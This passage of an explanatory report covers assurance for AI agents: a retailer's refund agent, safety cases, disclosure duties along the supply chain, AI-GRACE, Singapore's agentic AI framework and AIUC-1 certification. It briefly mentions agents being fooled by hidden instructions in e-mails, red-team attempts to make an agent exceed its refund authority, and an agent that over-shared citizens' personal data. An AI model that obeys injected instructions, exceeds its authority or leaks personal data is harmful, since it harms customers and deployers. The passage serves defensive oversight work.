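| Payment records | Staff can reconstruct every refund | Any gap | All payments stop |

Some alarms will be due to chance. An agent that averages exactly ten unauthorised refunds a year has about a 1% chance of making four or more in a given month. One that averages one large unauthorised refund a year has about a 26% chance of making at least two in a year. The retailer can tolerate the second kind of false alarm because the response takes only some of the clerks' time, but it would need stronger grounds to shut the agent down completely.

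Indicators also depend on detection. Suppose staff check a random one in 20 refunds and find one that was unauthorised. The best estimate of the true number is about 20, so comparing the one they found with a limit of ten would be a serious mistake. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deciding how to deploy agents, warn that an absence of incidents means something only if monitoring could have revealed them. They would let a company narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective response, but require a new decision before giving it more authority, so a good year for the refund agent shouldn't raise its limit automatically.

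Lee and colleagues build on the dynamic approach with a design for three connected tools. One would update the safety case after each round of testing, another would let a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions. The checking tool could also examine alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, so a reviewer could see evidence about the agent and its management together. However, software can only flag claims that someone has connected to a measurement.

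### Who must tell whom what?

The retailer can't write the whole argument alone, because the model needs its own safety argument, as in the BIG argument of Habli and colleagues. Agents also often involve an integrator, a company that connects a developer's model to tools and sells the result to the deployer as an agent. The retailer built the refund agent itself, so it is both integrator and deployer, but many companies buy a finished agent.

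| Party | Its part of the argument | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in tests, including when an e-mail contains hidden instructions | To the integrator: the exact version, the test conditions and failures, known weaknesses, and notice before any change |
| Integrator | The agent stays within its permissions when it uses its tools | To the deployer: the developer's conditions, the agent's tools and limits, test results, and any settings the deployer must not change |
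| Deployer | The remaining risk is acceptable for this business and its customers | To customers: that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide, and how to reach a person |

Conditions have to be passed down this chain, as they are between railway safety cases. Suppose the developer has tested its model against hidden instructions only in English, and the integrator passes that condition on to the retailer. When the retailer starts selling in Spain a year later, it can send Spanish e-mails to a clerk or pay for new tests. If the integrator had left the condition out, the retailer would not have known that it needed to do either.

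Companies that deploy agents should report failures to the developer of the underlying model. An e-mail that fools one retailer's agent will probably fool others built on the same model, and the developer may be the only party able to fix the weakness.

Suppliers will sometimes refuse to disclose what the deployer needs, and a small retailer has little power to insist. IMDA advises companies to settle responsibilities by contract and, if a supplier's agent remains too opaque, to restrict its uses or the data it can reach. According to one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD by default confines agents in purchased software to that software's own platform, so they can't act across the company's other systems. Such limits let the deployer make a narrower claim that it can support by itself.

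### What has been tried?

AI-GRACE, by Cuneo and colleagues, comes closest to joining the two approaches on paper. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001, among other sources, but assesses one use of an agent at a time. The organisation first writes down its aims and legal duties and looks for risks in seven areas. It then decides what it must test before deployment, enforce during operation, and keep as evidence. The resulting decision sets an "operating envelope", which lists the agent's permitted actions, its limits, and the conditions for escalating a case or withdrawing its authority. The decision also gives the agent a level of independence from 0 to 4. The refund agent would be at level 3 because it carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval. At level 2, a person approves each action.

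Cuneo and colleagues illustrate AI-GRACE with a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain bills and arrange payments. The bank already has sound payment systems, but it has no tests for the assistant and no controls on the assistant's access to those systems. The decision in the example therefore authorises engineering and testing but not deployment. It is encouraging that the method can lead to a refusal to deploy. But the minimum record consists of linked registers, requirements and decisions, and the bank would still have to write the argument that joins them. Cuneo and colleagues state that nobody has validated AI-GRACE empirically, and they propose comparing it with ordinary practice on matched cases.

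Companies have made more practical use of Singapore's framework, which the government launched on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Version 1.5, published in May, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies.

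In one of them, the software company Dayos replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos sorted the requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no figure for how often the agent was wrong.

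In another case study, Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. One agent helped citizens apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers read the agent's reasoning and found that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. A company could have a good data policy and never discover this problem without running the agent, so testing has to accompany policy. None of these case studies compares companies that follow the framework with companies that don't.

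AIUC's certification scheme, AIUC-1, does test agents. According to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC first helps the customer find and fix gaps in its controls, then tests the agent with realistic attacks. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to do these audits. Sigman describes AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as complementary, with AIUC-1 covering a specific agent and ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation.

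Some suppliers already hold AIUC-1 certificates. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) lists one for Ada, which sells customer-service agents. Fieldguide, whose agents help auditors, holds both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates (Fieldguide, 2026). According to its announcement, AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios, and tests of the agent's behaviour are repeated at least quarterly.

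AIUC illustrates its approach with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company shows how it restricts the agent's tools, limits transactions and records each use of a tool. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The company, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These controls and test results would be much better evidence for subclaim 1 than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But by the rule of three, a few thousand tests without a failure would not support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

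Zeltser raises several doubts about the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The supplier chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. That is a fair point about insured losses, but a customer whom an agent wrongly refuses might never make a claim. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors would also forbid AIUC's help with fixing gaps.

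Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Neither Sigman nor AIUC offers data on whether certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones.

### Is it worth the trouble?

The obvious objection is cost. If a clerk spends ten minutes on each of the 2,000 large cases, approving them takes about 333 hours a year. At $30 an hour, raising the limit would save the retailer about $10,000 a year, less the cost of staff time spent checking large refunds afterwards. Six thousand tests and an outside review could easily cost more than that, in which case the retailer should leave the limit at $200. It therefore makes sense to work through the safety case on paper before paying for the tests.

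Companies can also match the effort to the risk. For example, an agent that only drafts replies for a clerk doesn't need 30,000 tests. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of independence. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at the higher levels need an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing.

The safety case and the ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessment need much of the same material. If the retailer keeps two copies, they will become inconsistent, and the risk register may still give the limit as $200 after it has risen to $2,000. It is better to keep one record and refer to it in both documents. Cuneo and colleagues likewise allow an organisation's existing systems to hold the linked parts of their record. Some extra writing is unavoidable, because an auditor wants proof that staff followed the procedure, while a reviewer wants to know why the evidence is good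 enough.

False reassurance is harder to deal with. A manager who sees a certificate and an approved safety case may think that two independent checks have passed. But if the auditor and the reviewer relied on the same test report, they could both have missed the same mistake. AIUC acknowledges a larger version of this problem, in which many companies depend on a few assurance providers or testing methods and become overconfident together.

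The retailer can reduce the danger by having the auditor and the reviewer examine different evidence. The auditor could trace changes and incidents through the company's records, while the reviewer tests the agent and checks its refunds. The safety case should also record which claims depend on the same evidence. These precautions won't help much if the finance director has already promised the savings to the board, so the payment software should enforce the daily cap and the automatic halts without anyone's approval.
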